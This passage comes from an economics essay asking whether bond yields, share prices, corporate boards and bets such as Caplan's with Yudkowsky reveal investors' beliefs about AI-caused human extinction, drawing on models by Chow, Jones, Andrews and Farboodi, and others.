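The rows without a race correspond to Chow and colleagues' theory with the risk of extinction removed. In those rows, a belief in explosive growth at an uncertain date would by itself raise thirty-year rates to between 5.7% and 7.2%, well below the 31% that applies once the explosion is certain. The rows with a race present a different difficulty. Chow and colleagues argue that lower saving raises rates, but in these rows saving and rates rise together. Households start by saving around 80% of everything the economy produces, and rates are high even though nobody in the model fears extinction.

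Maresca admits that the saving figures are extreme, and real people would need the money for rent long before their saving rate reached 80%. In his model, no household gets ahead of the others either, because they all save equally and end up with equal shares. The idea that people might save more because they expect AI to replace them is more believable than the numbers.

His newer model points the other way. In the paper, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reproduces in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labour and some households fare better than others. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the return on safe lending falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. This resembles the case in Chen's model of a household that consumes less while the economy booms, and so values safe bonds as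 insurance against the boom.

The same economist, about a year apart, derived real interest rates of 16% and of almost zero from the prospect of transformative AI. Both models are coherent. They differ mainly in their assumptions about who ends up owning the proceeds and what people can do about it beforehand, and a bond yield doesn't show which assumptions investors are making.

### Bond yields when new AI models come out

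We can avoid some of these difficulties by looking at how rates change when investors learn something new about AI, instead of at their level. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, examined US government bond yields around 15 major model releases in 2023 and 2024 from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They compared yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after it, a span of about six weeks. They started so early because some outsiders see a new model before the public does.

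Long-term yields were on average more than 0.12 percentage points lower by the end of the window around a release. They should have risen if releases made investors more confident of a boom or more afraid of extinction. Most of the decline began about seven trading days before the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds and corporate bonds fell in much the same way.

With only 15 events, the fall might be a coincidence. To check, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random trading days and measured how yields changed around them. For government bonds of ten years or longer, random dates gave an average change as large as the real one only 2% to 3% of the time. With a shorter window of five trading days on each side, random dates matched the real change 11% to 12% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. Fed meetings, inflation reports and technology companies' earnings announcements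 did not explain the pattern.

Yields moved by ordinary amounts around releases but tended to fall. Andrews and Farboodi say they had expected unusually large moves in both directions, since important news should sometimes be good and sometimes bad. The events also overlap. Three of the releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023, when American yields were falling steeply because investors had begun to expect interest-rate cuts, so the six-week windows count parts of that fall more than once. Random dates bunch together like this less often. Andrews and Farboodi do, however, get similar results from the median release, which a few unusual weeks cannot shift very far.

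If the fall is real, a simplified version of Andrews and Farboodi's model implies that the average release led investors to lower their estimate of the yearly probability of "doom" or "bliss" by 0.132 percentage points, to lower their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.132/γ points, or to do some of each. "Doom" is extinction, and "bliss" is abundance so complete that owning assets no longer matters. An extra dollar is worthless in either case, so the two affect every asset price identically, and Andrews and Farboodi write that their model offers "no hope of telling the two apart".

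The first possibility is hard to believe on its own. Over 15 releases, it would mean that the yearly risk investors perceived fell by about two percentage points in total. Unless their fear grew between releases, investors must have started 2023 believing the yearly risk was at least 2%. According to the interest-rate equation, that risk alone would have put the real rate at 2% or more, but the entire thirty-year real rate was then 1.6%.

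Lower growth forecasts were the more natural explanation for the 2025 results, and the authors allowed that recent releases might have disappointed investors. Their later work makes this explanation harder to accept. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 releases from four labs between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell and stayed lower for weeks, and the falls were concentrated around releases that, judging by a crowdsourced forecast, were good news about the pace of AI progress. Evidence of faster progress seems to lower long-term rates, whereas Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that it raises them, whether the result is a boom or human extinction.

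Falling yields have several possible explanations. Investors may be buying safe bonds because they fear for their jobs or their other assets, as in Maresca's newer model. Or they may expect AI to enlarge the tax base and make the US government less likely to default, which would lower the yield it has to pay. Andrews and Farboodi considered this second explanation in 2025 and found some evidence against it. If it were right, corporate bonds should have gained less than government bonds, but the gap between their yields hardly changed. The asset manager PIMCO favours a combination of the two explanations in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields mean falling hopes for growth.

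On any of these explanations, news about AI moves long-term bond yields, which suggests that at least some investors take AI's larger consequences seriously. But the direction of the movement does not suggest that they are becoming more afraid of extinction. If that fear did grow when the models came out, something else outweighed its effect on yields.

### Yields in November 2026

Real rates are higher than when Chow and colleagues first wrote. On 23 November 2026, inflation-linked US government bonds yielded 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over thirty, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). The thirty-year yield is about twice what it was at the end of 2022. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that the government had to offer 2.903% on ten-year inflation-linked bonds at an auction on 19 November, the most since July 2002.

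If the whole rise in the thirty-year rate since 2022 came from fear of extinction, investors would now believe in an extra risk of about 1.6% a year, or a 38% chance that humanity dies out within thirty years. The rise could equally come from a 1.6-point increase in expected growth, if γ is 1. There are also more ordinary explanations. American consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate in December. The government is borrowing to cover large deficits, and AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin mentioned a bond of around $27 billion from Meta and said that such borrowing was probably already raising rates.

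Data-center borrowing complicates the argument because it links interest rates to AI regardless of what savers expect. A company that borrows to build a data center raises the demand for savings, so the rate goes up even if every lender thinks AI will be about as important as the spreadsheet.

Halperin does not think the higher yields overturn his argument. The thirty-year real rate was 2.75% when he spoke, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the normal historical range. The ten-year rate reached 4.41% in January 2000, when few investors were pricing in superhuman AI. He accepts that nobody could tell from interest rates whether investors expect growth of 5% a year instead of 2% or 3%. He thinks rates can only rule out that investors confidently expect something like 30% growth soon.

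The same is roughly true of extinction. If investors believed that humanity had a 50% chance of dying out within ten years, that would add about 6.9 percentage points to the ten-year real rate, which was 2.78% in total. A strong enough fear of survivable disasters could hide this increase, but to leave yields as smooth as they are, it would have to offset the fear of extinction almost perfectly at five, ten and thirty years. It is much more likely that the investors who set bond prices don't expect to die so soon.

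A smaller fear of extinction would not stand out from other movements in interest rates. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median machine learning researcher who answered gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. If bond investors believed in a 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over the next thirty years, the thirty-year real rate would be about 0.35 percentage points higher. The ten-year real yield rose by almost as much in ten eventful days, from 2.63% on 6 November 2026 to 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

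## The case that shareholders' lives should count

A board can know that its shareholders want to live, even though no share price or interest rate shows how much they would mind dying in an extinction. Some therefore argue that a board should serve shareholder welfare, meaning everything its shareholders care about, including their own survival, even when that lowers the share price.

Shareholders often want more from a company than a high share price. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) mentions a General Motors shareholder who buys the company's cars and so prefers low prices, and another who works there and prefers high wages. Most other shareholders share neither preference, so a board has some excuse for ignoring both. It doesn't have that excuse for ignoring shareholders' survival, because nearly all of them want to stay alive.

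### Harm that shareholders cannot undo

In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that a company should generally make as much money as it can within the law and ethical custom, and leave good causes to its owners. If a company gives $1 million to a hospital, it spends the money of some shareholders who would rather have helped a school. If it pays the money out to shareholders instead, each can choose how to use their share. On this view a higher market value is good for all shareholders, because they can spend the extra money on whatever else they care about.

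Hart and Zingales accept this argument for charity but show that it fails when shareholders cannot undo a company's harm with their own money. One of their examples is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, the kind used in mass shootings. A shareholder who worries about these shootings could spend her extra dividends on gun control, but that might achieve less than Walmart could by not selling the magazines.

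Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to spend dividends on repairs. Shareholders could only try to offset the risk beforehand, by putting the extra profits into safety research. The earlier project that raises payouts by 2% adds $14.7 billion to the company's $1.5 trillion value and one percentage point to the probability of extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that spending could remove at most half of a 1% extinction risk from AI, and that spending a full year of US GDP would remove a quarter of it. On those assumptions, $14.7 billion would offset about one six-thousandth of the added risk. Jones chose the values for illustration, since nobody knows how well such spending works. But safety research would have to be thousands of times more effective than this for the extra profits to offset the added risk.

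Hart and Zingales do not discuss extinction. In their model the damage falls on outsiders, so shareholders object only out of conscience. In one example, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. A shareholder votes for the clean option only if a dollar of damage to other people matters to her at least five-sixths as much as a dollar of profit. With extinction, even a wholly selfish shareholder would object to the project if the danger to her own life outweighed her gain. Economists have a standard way to compare the two.

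### Putting a price on a small risk

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds one chance in 10,000 of dying that year. Each year they receive an extra $10 million in total, and the added risk kills one of them on average. Economists would put the value of a statistical life at $10 million, roughly the figure US government agencies use. This figure is the rate at which the workers trade money for small changes in their own risk of death, not a sum for which any of them agreed to die.

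At that rate, a 1% risk of death costs each person $100,000. This is more than the average American produces in a year, which is about $86,000 according to a Stanford article about Jones's work (Gilson, 2026). A 1% risk is also a hundred times larger than the one those workers accepted, so this calculation applies the rate well beyond the example.

The method fails for large risks. The same multiplication puts the cost of a 50% risk of death at $5 million, but most people could not pay that much to avoid such a risk, and many would refuse that much to face it. A person's wealth limits what she can pay for safety, but not what she might demand for giving it up. That limit does not apply to the shareholder, because the board is in effect offering her money to accept a risk.

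We can use an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), to check how quickly the method goes wrong. Jones spreads the $10 million over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old American might still live, which makes a year of life worth $250,000, about six times what the average person consumes in a year. If the 40-year-old's risk aversion is 2, these figures determine how much extra consumption for the rest of her life would compensate her for a single immediate risk of death.

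| Immediate risk of death | Extra consumption by simple multiplication | Extra consumption she would actually demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 200% |
| 15% | 90% | No amount is enough |

No amount of money is enough for the 15% risk because, with a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited wealth could make her only a sixth more satisfied than she is now. So although $100,000 is a reasonable price for a risk of one percentage point, multiplying it by 50 for a 50-point risk would be badly wrong.

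People also disagree about the $10 million. According to the economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones's argument at a conference, Judy Chevalier replied that society's spending on asteroid risk implies a value of life closer to $750,000. That evidence is hard to interpret, because free-riding would keep spending low even if people valued their lives highly. But $750,000 is useful as a low estimate, and it would reduce the price of a one-point risk to $7,500.

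The official figure could also be too low for extinction, because it is based on dangers that kill people one at a time and leave their children alive to inherit. Many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, but Jones acknowledges that his 2023 model treats the two as equivalent, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way.

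### One company, all companies, one life

A shareholder whose entire $10,000 portfolio is in the company gains $98 from the project. A diversified shareholder with the same amount invested, who owns a small part of nearly every listed company, loses money. Suppose the company makes up 1% of the stock market, which would put the whole market at $150 trillion. She then has $100 in the company, which gains 98 cents, and $9,900 in others, which lose 1%, or $99, because extinction would end their payouts too. Her net loss is about $98.

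| What the board counts | Effect on a shareholder with $10,000 in shares |
|---|---|
| The company's own value, if she holds only its shares | Gain of $98 |
| The value of all listed companies, if she is diversified | Loss of $98 |
| Her own survival, at $10 million per statistical life | Loss of $100,000 |

A board acting for diversified shareholders would reject the project. But it would still accept a one-percentage-point extinction risk for a project that slightly more than doubled the company's payouts and had no other effects. A shareholder who owns more companies would lose more dividends in an extinction, but none of those companies' share prices includes the value of her life.

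Her financial loss would reach $100,000 only if she owned $10 million in shares. Even then, it might be smaller than the cost of the risk to her life, because richer people generally pay more for safety. With Chevalier's lower value of life, the risk to her life would still cost a shareholder with $10,000 in shares more than 75 times her financial loss.

The company's $14.7 billion gain is enough to compensate only 147,000 people for the risk at $100,000 each. But a company of this size has millions of owners, if we count everyone who holds its shares through a pension or an investment fund.

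### What people would pay to be safer

Economists once measured catastrophes mainly by how much they would reduce consumption. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2021) convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption, so that one calculation can include both. They estimate that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because pandemics can also damage the economy. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that deaths matter so much in these calculations because death takes away all of a person's satisfaction, while a fall in consumption takes away only a little of each person's.

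By Jones's figure of six, a disaster that killed one person in a hundred would be about as bad as a permanent 6% fall in everyone's consumption. Investors would see the fall in consumption in company profits, but they might see little effect from the deaths if the survivors went on buying and producing as before.

Jones (2025) estimates how much a society should spend each year to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He first multiplies three numbers: how effectively spending reduces the risk, how large the risk is, and how many years of consumption a life is worth. He assumes that the risk is 1% and that spending 1% more would reduce it by 0.01% of its size, an effectiveness of 0.01. He values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so by this estimate society should spend roughly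 1.8% of GDP on safety.

Jones regards those inputs as cautious, and his full model gives much higher numbers. People in the model care only about themselves and face a single 1% risk in ten years' time, which spending can reduce only to the extent described earlier. They would spend 15.8% of GDP a year for those ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

| Change to Jones's assumptions | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
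|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also value future generations, to a modest extent | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he had chosen. The risk ran from 0% to 2%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time available from five to twenty years. Spending could remove anywhere from none to all of the risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These results depend on the ranges, and Jones had little evidence for some of them, so the 65% shouldn't be read as the probability that such spending is worthwhile.

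Gilson puts one percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. If the board of the $1.5 trillion company cared only about market value, it would pay at most $15 billion, once, to remove a one-percentage-point risk. Part of the difference is due to the company's value being much smaller than the American economy, but most of it comes from counting lives.

People have made sacrifices of this size before. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the first phase of Covid-19, a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, though he adds that there is little sense that this was the right amount. Another weakness of the comparison is that people who stayed at home were often protecting themselves, whereas people asked to pay to prevent extinction could free-ride on what others pay.

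Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report still larger numbers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They imagine a planner who acts for all humanity in a world where AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year. With a risk aversion of 1, this planner would give up 87.5% of everyone's consumption, every year, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would give up at least 10% to remove both a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after fifty years.

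Giving up 87.5% of consumption is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because consumption is growing at 30% a year. People who gave up that share would consume as much as they do today after about seven years, and more from then on.

### The risks people would take for a longer life

If AI could make people much richer or cure their diseases, they might accept some risk of extinction. Jones (2023) calculates how much. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people use it. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as 10% more consumption is worth more than 1% of a life. A year of life is now worth six years' consumption, so the 1% risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. People should stop using AI when they have become so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

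How soon that happens depends on risk aversion. If it is 1, people keep using AI for 40 years, consume 55 times as much as before and run a total extinction risk of one in three. If it is 2, they stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% risk. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all, at either level of risk aversion. The conclusion depends heavily on risk aversion and the yearly risk, and nobody knows either precisely.

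In the second model, people face the whole extinction risk at once, and AI then raises growth permanently from 2% to 10%. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | People live as long as before | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Cures make such a difference because extra years of life do not lose their appeal the way extra consumption does. If risk aversion is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the limit only from 4.9% to 7.1%, while halving the death rate would raise it to 29%.

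Most of the 29% comes from the lower death rate. In the model, people discount each future year by 2%, of which 1% is for impatience and 1% for the chance of dying. If AI halves the death rate, they discount by only 1.5%, and the same yearly satisfaction, added up over the future, is worth a third more. They would therefore accept up to a 25% risk of losing it all, even if their consumption didn't rise. Jones's assumption about the death rate is optimistic, however, since it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

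Growiec and Prettner find a much stricter limit. When AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and risk aversion is 1.5, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%. With a risk aversion of 1, the limit is 45%.

The 0.28% figure deserves little weight because it depends on an extreme assumption about how good life already is. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to stay alive. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model, and a statistical life is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. People with so much to lose and so little to gain from more money would refuse almost any risk. With a risk aversion of 1, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, which is much closer to how people actually behave.

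Counting shareholders' lives might not make boards more cautious, mainly because AI could produce cures. A share price also leaves out most of a cure's value, because it includes only what the company can charge for it. A board that counted lives would therefore reject some profitable projects that might kill people and approve some unprofitable ones that might save lives. Whether it took more or fewer risks overall would depend on how much it expected AI to lengthen life.

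It would also depend on whether the cures could come later. Jones's limits come from comparing using a risky AI now with never using it, but he notes that waiting until the risk is lower may be better. Someone who could get nearly all the benefits ten years later, at a tenth of the risk, has much less reason to use the AI now.

### When fear makes people impatient

*The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner's paper comparing one person's death with everyone's, raises a different doubt. It argues that fear of extinction makes people impatient, which gives them less reason to pay for anything whose benefits arrive late, including protection against extinction. If so, a board that convinced its shareholders of the danger might find them less willing to pay for safety.

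The effect can be large for dangers far in the future. If the yearly risk of extinction rises from 0.1% to 2%, the chance that humanity survives long enough to use a defence it will need in fifty years falls from 95% to 36%.

It is much weaker when the spending removes the danger people fear. Growiec and Prettner make this exception: people who believe a measure will work can lower their estimate of the risk as soon as they approve it. Their model does not include a choice of how much to spend on prevention, so it cannot show which effect is stronger. In Jones's 2025 model, which does include one, spending rises with the risk, from 8.3% of GDP for a 0.5% risk to 23.2% for a 2% risk. A board deciding whether to create a new risk is also close to the exception, because refusing the project removes that risk immediately.

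### Shareholders who want different things

So far the shareholder has been an average American, but real shareholders differ in age, which would change their answers. Leaving aside money and impatience, suppose AI would give everyone 40 more healthy years. An 80-year-old who otherwise expects to live ten more years would gain from taking any extinction risk below 80%. For a 30-year-old who expects fifty more years, the limit is 44%, and she has more time to wait for a safer version. Older people also tend to own more shares, so a vote weighted by shares would favour their view.

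Wealth, by contrast, generally makes people more cautious. In Jones's simpler model, with a risk aversion of 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, someone who consumes half the American average would use the AI for more than eleven years and accept a total risk of about 11%. Someone who consumes twice the average would not use it at all, because she has more to lose and needs money less. Shareholders are richer than most people, so they may be less willing than the world's poor to risk extinction to become richer.

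This caution may not extend to the people who control the company. A founder with $10 billion in its shares would gain $98 million from the 2% project, far more than the official price of a 1% risk to her life. She might still refuse, since another $98 million might mean very little to someone so rich. But Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make such decisions, and they think these people's careers suggest an unusually low fear of extinction.

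Even shareholders of the same age and wealth may disagree about the risk of extinction. Someone with $10,000 in the company and a $10 million value of life should support the project if she believes it adds less than about one chance in 50,000 of extinction, and oppose it if she thinks the chance is higher. Honest experts' estimates differ by far more than that. Market value at least combines investors' different opinions into one number, whereas a board that counts lives must decide whose estimate to use. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that managers could use ethical concerns as a cover for their own interests. A manager who wanted to cancel a project for selfish reasons could claim that it might cause extinction.

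Finally, extinction would kill everyone who owns no shares. Their interests mostly agree with the shareholders' when a project offers small profits for a large risk of extinction, because the shareholders would refuse it for their own sake. The two groups' interests diverge when the profits are large. If a project offered every shareholder $150,000 in return for a one-percentage-point risk of extinction, a board that counted only its shareholders' lives and money would accept, and billions of other people would face the same risk and receive nothing.

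## Whether a correct forecast of extinction can earn money

Market value combines investors' opinions only if they have a reason to trade on them. An investor who learns early that a cruise line's ships are unsafe can sell its shares today and buy them back for less when everyone else finds out. Her selling lowers the price, so the price reflects what she knows. But she sells only because she expects others to find out. After human extinction, no one would be left to find out, so someone who forecasts it correctly can profit only from what happens beforehand.

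### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks a correct forecast of extinction could earn money before the disaster. He often asks people who fear AI why they don't bet against the stock market. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he argues that prices would have to fall once people recognized that doom might be coming, not only when it arrived. Anyone who saw the danger early could then profit while there was still time to spend the money. Hindustan Times adds that successful trades would give the pessimists credibility well before the disaster.

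Cowen's best argument, in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), is that anyone who expects no fall in the market before extinction is predicting that years of events and argument won't persuade any more investors. He asks why she should already be convinced. If she puts the risk of extinction at 30% and other investors put it at 1%, she should expect new evidence, on average, to bring them closer to her figure. If she doesn't, she has to explain why the evidence will come too late.

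However, growing fear might not lower share prices. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy shares. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and might therefore kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. News of a more powerful AI supports both beliefs, so it could raise both share prices and fear. But this only partly answers Cowen, because someone can own Nvidia shares and also insure against a panic.

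The table shows who would pay a correct pessimist under five possible trades, and when.

| Trade | Who pays | When | How it can fail even if she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell borrowed shares and buy them back later (short selling) | Investors who bought at the higher price | When prices fall | Prices rise until the end |
| Borrow for decades and spend the money now | The lender | Immediately | She repays much of the loan before the end |
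| Buy options that pay in a crash | The seller of the options | During the crash | No crash comes first |
| Buy insurance on a bank's debt (a credit-default swap) | The fund or bank that sold the insurance | When the insured bank defaults | The seller fails in the same disaster |
| Buy shares in cybersecurity firms | Later buyers of the shares | When more people fear hacking | The price already allows for the hacking |

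### Waiting for a crash

Short selling is expensive if prices take years to fall. Suppose share prices rise by 7% a year. An investor who sells $10,000 of borrowed shares will owe shares worth about $19,700 after ten years. If a panic about AI then halves their price, she can buy them back for about $9,800, making a profit of less than $200, ignoring interest and the dividends she owes the lender. She also needs enough cash to keep the position open, because her broker will demand more collateral as prices rise.

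If humanity dies out with no panic beforehand, a short seller never has to return the shares she borrowed. That doesn't help her, because brokers usually hold the money from a short sale as security, so she could not have spent it.

Cowen's latest suggestion, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), avoids the worst of these costs. He proposes spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts and keeping the rest of one's savings in shares. A put is the right to sell something at a fixed price before a given date. It becomes valuable if the market price falls far enough, and its owner can lose only what she paid for it.

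The journalist Tom Chivers expects AI to make the economy boom but sees some chance that it kills everyone. He said that betting against shares would be a terrible idea if the economy boomed and pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied that many of the bad futures include a period of great worry, when the owner of a put option could cash in before everyone died.

Suppose a share index stands at $100, and a put that lets its owner sell at $60 within the year costs 50 cents. An investor who spends $5,000 a year gets 10,000 puts. If the index falls to $40, each put is worth $20 and she collects $200,000, forty times what she paid that year. She breaks even on average if a crash of this size has a 2.5% chance of happening each year.

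Suppose the chance of an ordinary crash is 1.5%. The put costs more than that chance justifies, as the recession dollar did, so the buyer breaks even only if AI adds another percentage point to the chance of a crash. If she believes that AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone each year, she needs half of those catastrophes to begin with a crash that leaves her time to collect. She might accept worse odds, as people do when they buy house insurance, although most lose money on it.

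Cowen suspects that the worriers don't buy puts because, deep down, they doubt that things will be that bad. That may be true of some of them, but many parents who know they could die young have no life insurance either.

### Borrowing and spending now

Taking out a long loan is the only one of the five trades that pays even if nobody else ever becomes afraid of extinction, because the borrower receives the money at the start. The economist Bryan Caplan has never met an AI pessimist who claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) argues that pessimists obviously would borrow this way if they took their own view seriously.

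Ordinary loans are badly suited to profiting from a correct forecast of extinction. Few lenders will wait thirty years for a single repayment, especially from someone who plans to spend everything. A household that borrows $100,000 for thirty years at 4% above inflation and repays it in equal yearly instalments pays about $5,800 a year. If humanity dies out after ten years, the household will already have paid back about $58,000.

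Even someone who could borrow freely might gain little. In *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (FEE, 2017), Tabarrok argues that selling shares helps only if the seller has a better use for the money. Other assets would be worthless too, and when someone spends everything at once, each additional purchase brings less enjoyment.

A saver with $1 million might plan to spend half now and half in later life. For simplicity, this example assumes that she earns no interest and that her marginal utility is inversely proportional to her consumption. If she learns that humanity has a 10% chance of dying out before her later life begins, her best plan is to spend about $526,000 now. Changing her plan benefits her only as much as an extra $1,400 would. If the chance is 50%, she should spend $667,000 now, and the change is worth about $58,000 to her.

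An investor who discovers that one company's dividends will fall by 10% can bet a large sum and earn roughly 10% of it. A saver has much less reason to find out about the risk of extinction, or to act on what she knows. Share prices might therefore reflect less of that risk than they would if every investor had thought about it carefully.

Donors are better placed to benefit, because a charity can use far more money than one person can enjoy. Cowen suggests sending the profits from such trades to Somalia. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish propose borrowing at low interest rates to pay for AI safety work, in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?*

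They also suggest betting on a rise in real interest rates by selling borrowed bonds. When investors in the earlier example came to fear extinction, a short seller would have gained $213 on each thirty-year bond, even if share prices were booming. But this trade also depends on other people becoming afraid. If yields fall, as they tended to do around new AI releases, the short seller loses money. The average fall that Andrews and Farboodi measured would cost her nearly 4% of the bond's price.

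### Profiting from milder dangers

Some trades pay out if AI does damage well short of extinction. Hindustan Times suggests credit-default swaps on regional banks, which may be easier to hack than large ones. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller compensates her if the bank fails to repay its debts. This would work well if hackers ruined a few banks, but the sellers might be unable to pay if hundreds failed. The US government had to rescue the insurer AIG in 2008 because it had sold so many similar contracts.

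People who expected more hacking have already made money on cybersecurity shares. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that CrowdStrike's share price had more than doubled in six months, to nearly 200 times the profit per share that analysts forecast for the coming year. At that price, a new buyer will make money only if hacking becomes worse than other investors already expect.

Such profits also don't show that the people who earned them are right about extinction. The blog Strange Loop Canon lists "We bought Nvidia" as one of two common replies to Cowen. Early buyers correctly predicted that demand for AI chips would rise sharply, but optimists who expected the chips to cure cancer predicted the same thing.

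### The Caplan and Yudkowsky bet

In January 2017, Caplan made a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that it could destroy humanity. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) sets out the terms. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human aims has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth on that date.

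Paying the pessimist in advance lets him collect before the world ends. If Yudkowsky is right, he has had $100 to spend, and if he is wrong, Caplan is alive to receive the $200. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses AI to end the world, but he writes that he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he can't be paid in any of those cases.

The arrangement is a loan that doubles $100 in thirteen years, a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. Caplan calls it mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that figure.

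We can calculate how likely extinction must be for the borrower to break even. If Yudkowsky can earn 2% a year after inflation, he would have to set aside about $155 in 2017 to have $200 in 2030. He received only $100, but he repays only if humanity survives. If *p* is the probability that it does not, he breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × $155 = $100

which gives a *p* of about 35%, equivalent to a risk of 3.3% a year. The answer depends heavily on the interest rate. If he could earn 1% the figure would be 43%, and if he could earn 3% it would be 27%.

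Yudkowsky commented under the original announcement, Caplan (2017), that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view, so we can't conclude from it that he put the probability above 35%. He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he was exploiting Caplan's luck to save the world. Caplan's side of the bet is also hard to interpret, because some of his 5.5% return compensates him for the chance that Yudkowsky forgets or refuses to pay.

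Larger stakes would not make such bets much more revealing. A borrower who cared only about money and put the risk of extinction at 90% should agree to repay up to about $1,290 for his $100. But if a bank would lend to him at 5%, he would have no reason to offer Caplan more than that, so the terms would reflect the interest rate on other loans rather than his estimate of the risk.

In 2026, Caplan made a second bet, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250 up front, and Colbourn must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030 if humanity survives. Because the bet runs for less than four years, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. If he can earn a 2% real return on the $250, he breaks even only if the chance of extinction by that date is about 46%, or at least 14% a year. Accepting these terms is stronger evidence of fear than accepting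 Yudkowsky's, though $250 is not much money.

Caplan has also bet against Holden Karnofsky, who expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether the change will be for better or worse. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if certain dramatic changes, such as a several-fold rise in world output, happen by the end of 2044. Nobody needs to pay in advance for a bet on a boom, because both men could be alive to settle it.

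### Prediction markets and refuge tickets

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay only if a stated event happens, and a contract's price usually indicates how likely traders think the event is. Suppose one contract pays $1 in 2040 if humanity has died out, and another pays $1 if it has not. The first is worth nothing because nobody would be alive to collect the money. The second pays in every future in which anyone can be paid, so traders should value it like a safe bond. The prices would therefore imply an extinction probability near zero even if every trader believed it was 50%.

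Forecasting websites that award points have the same problem. A forecaster receives her score only if humanity survives, so she scores best by always predicting survival.

*Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and know more. A trader who predicted in 2026 that opinion would change could then profit in 2030. However, the later bets would need a way to avoid the same bias towards zero.

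The economist Robin Hanson proposes trading something that stays valuable until extinction is very near. *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, describes a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs would live there, and it would open every six months for supplies and new residents. A refuge ticket would give its owner one of the amateur places for a particular period. Investors could buy and sell the tickets years in advance, along with tickets to a matching holiday resort.

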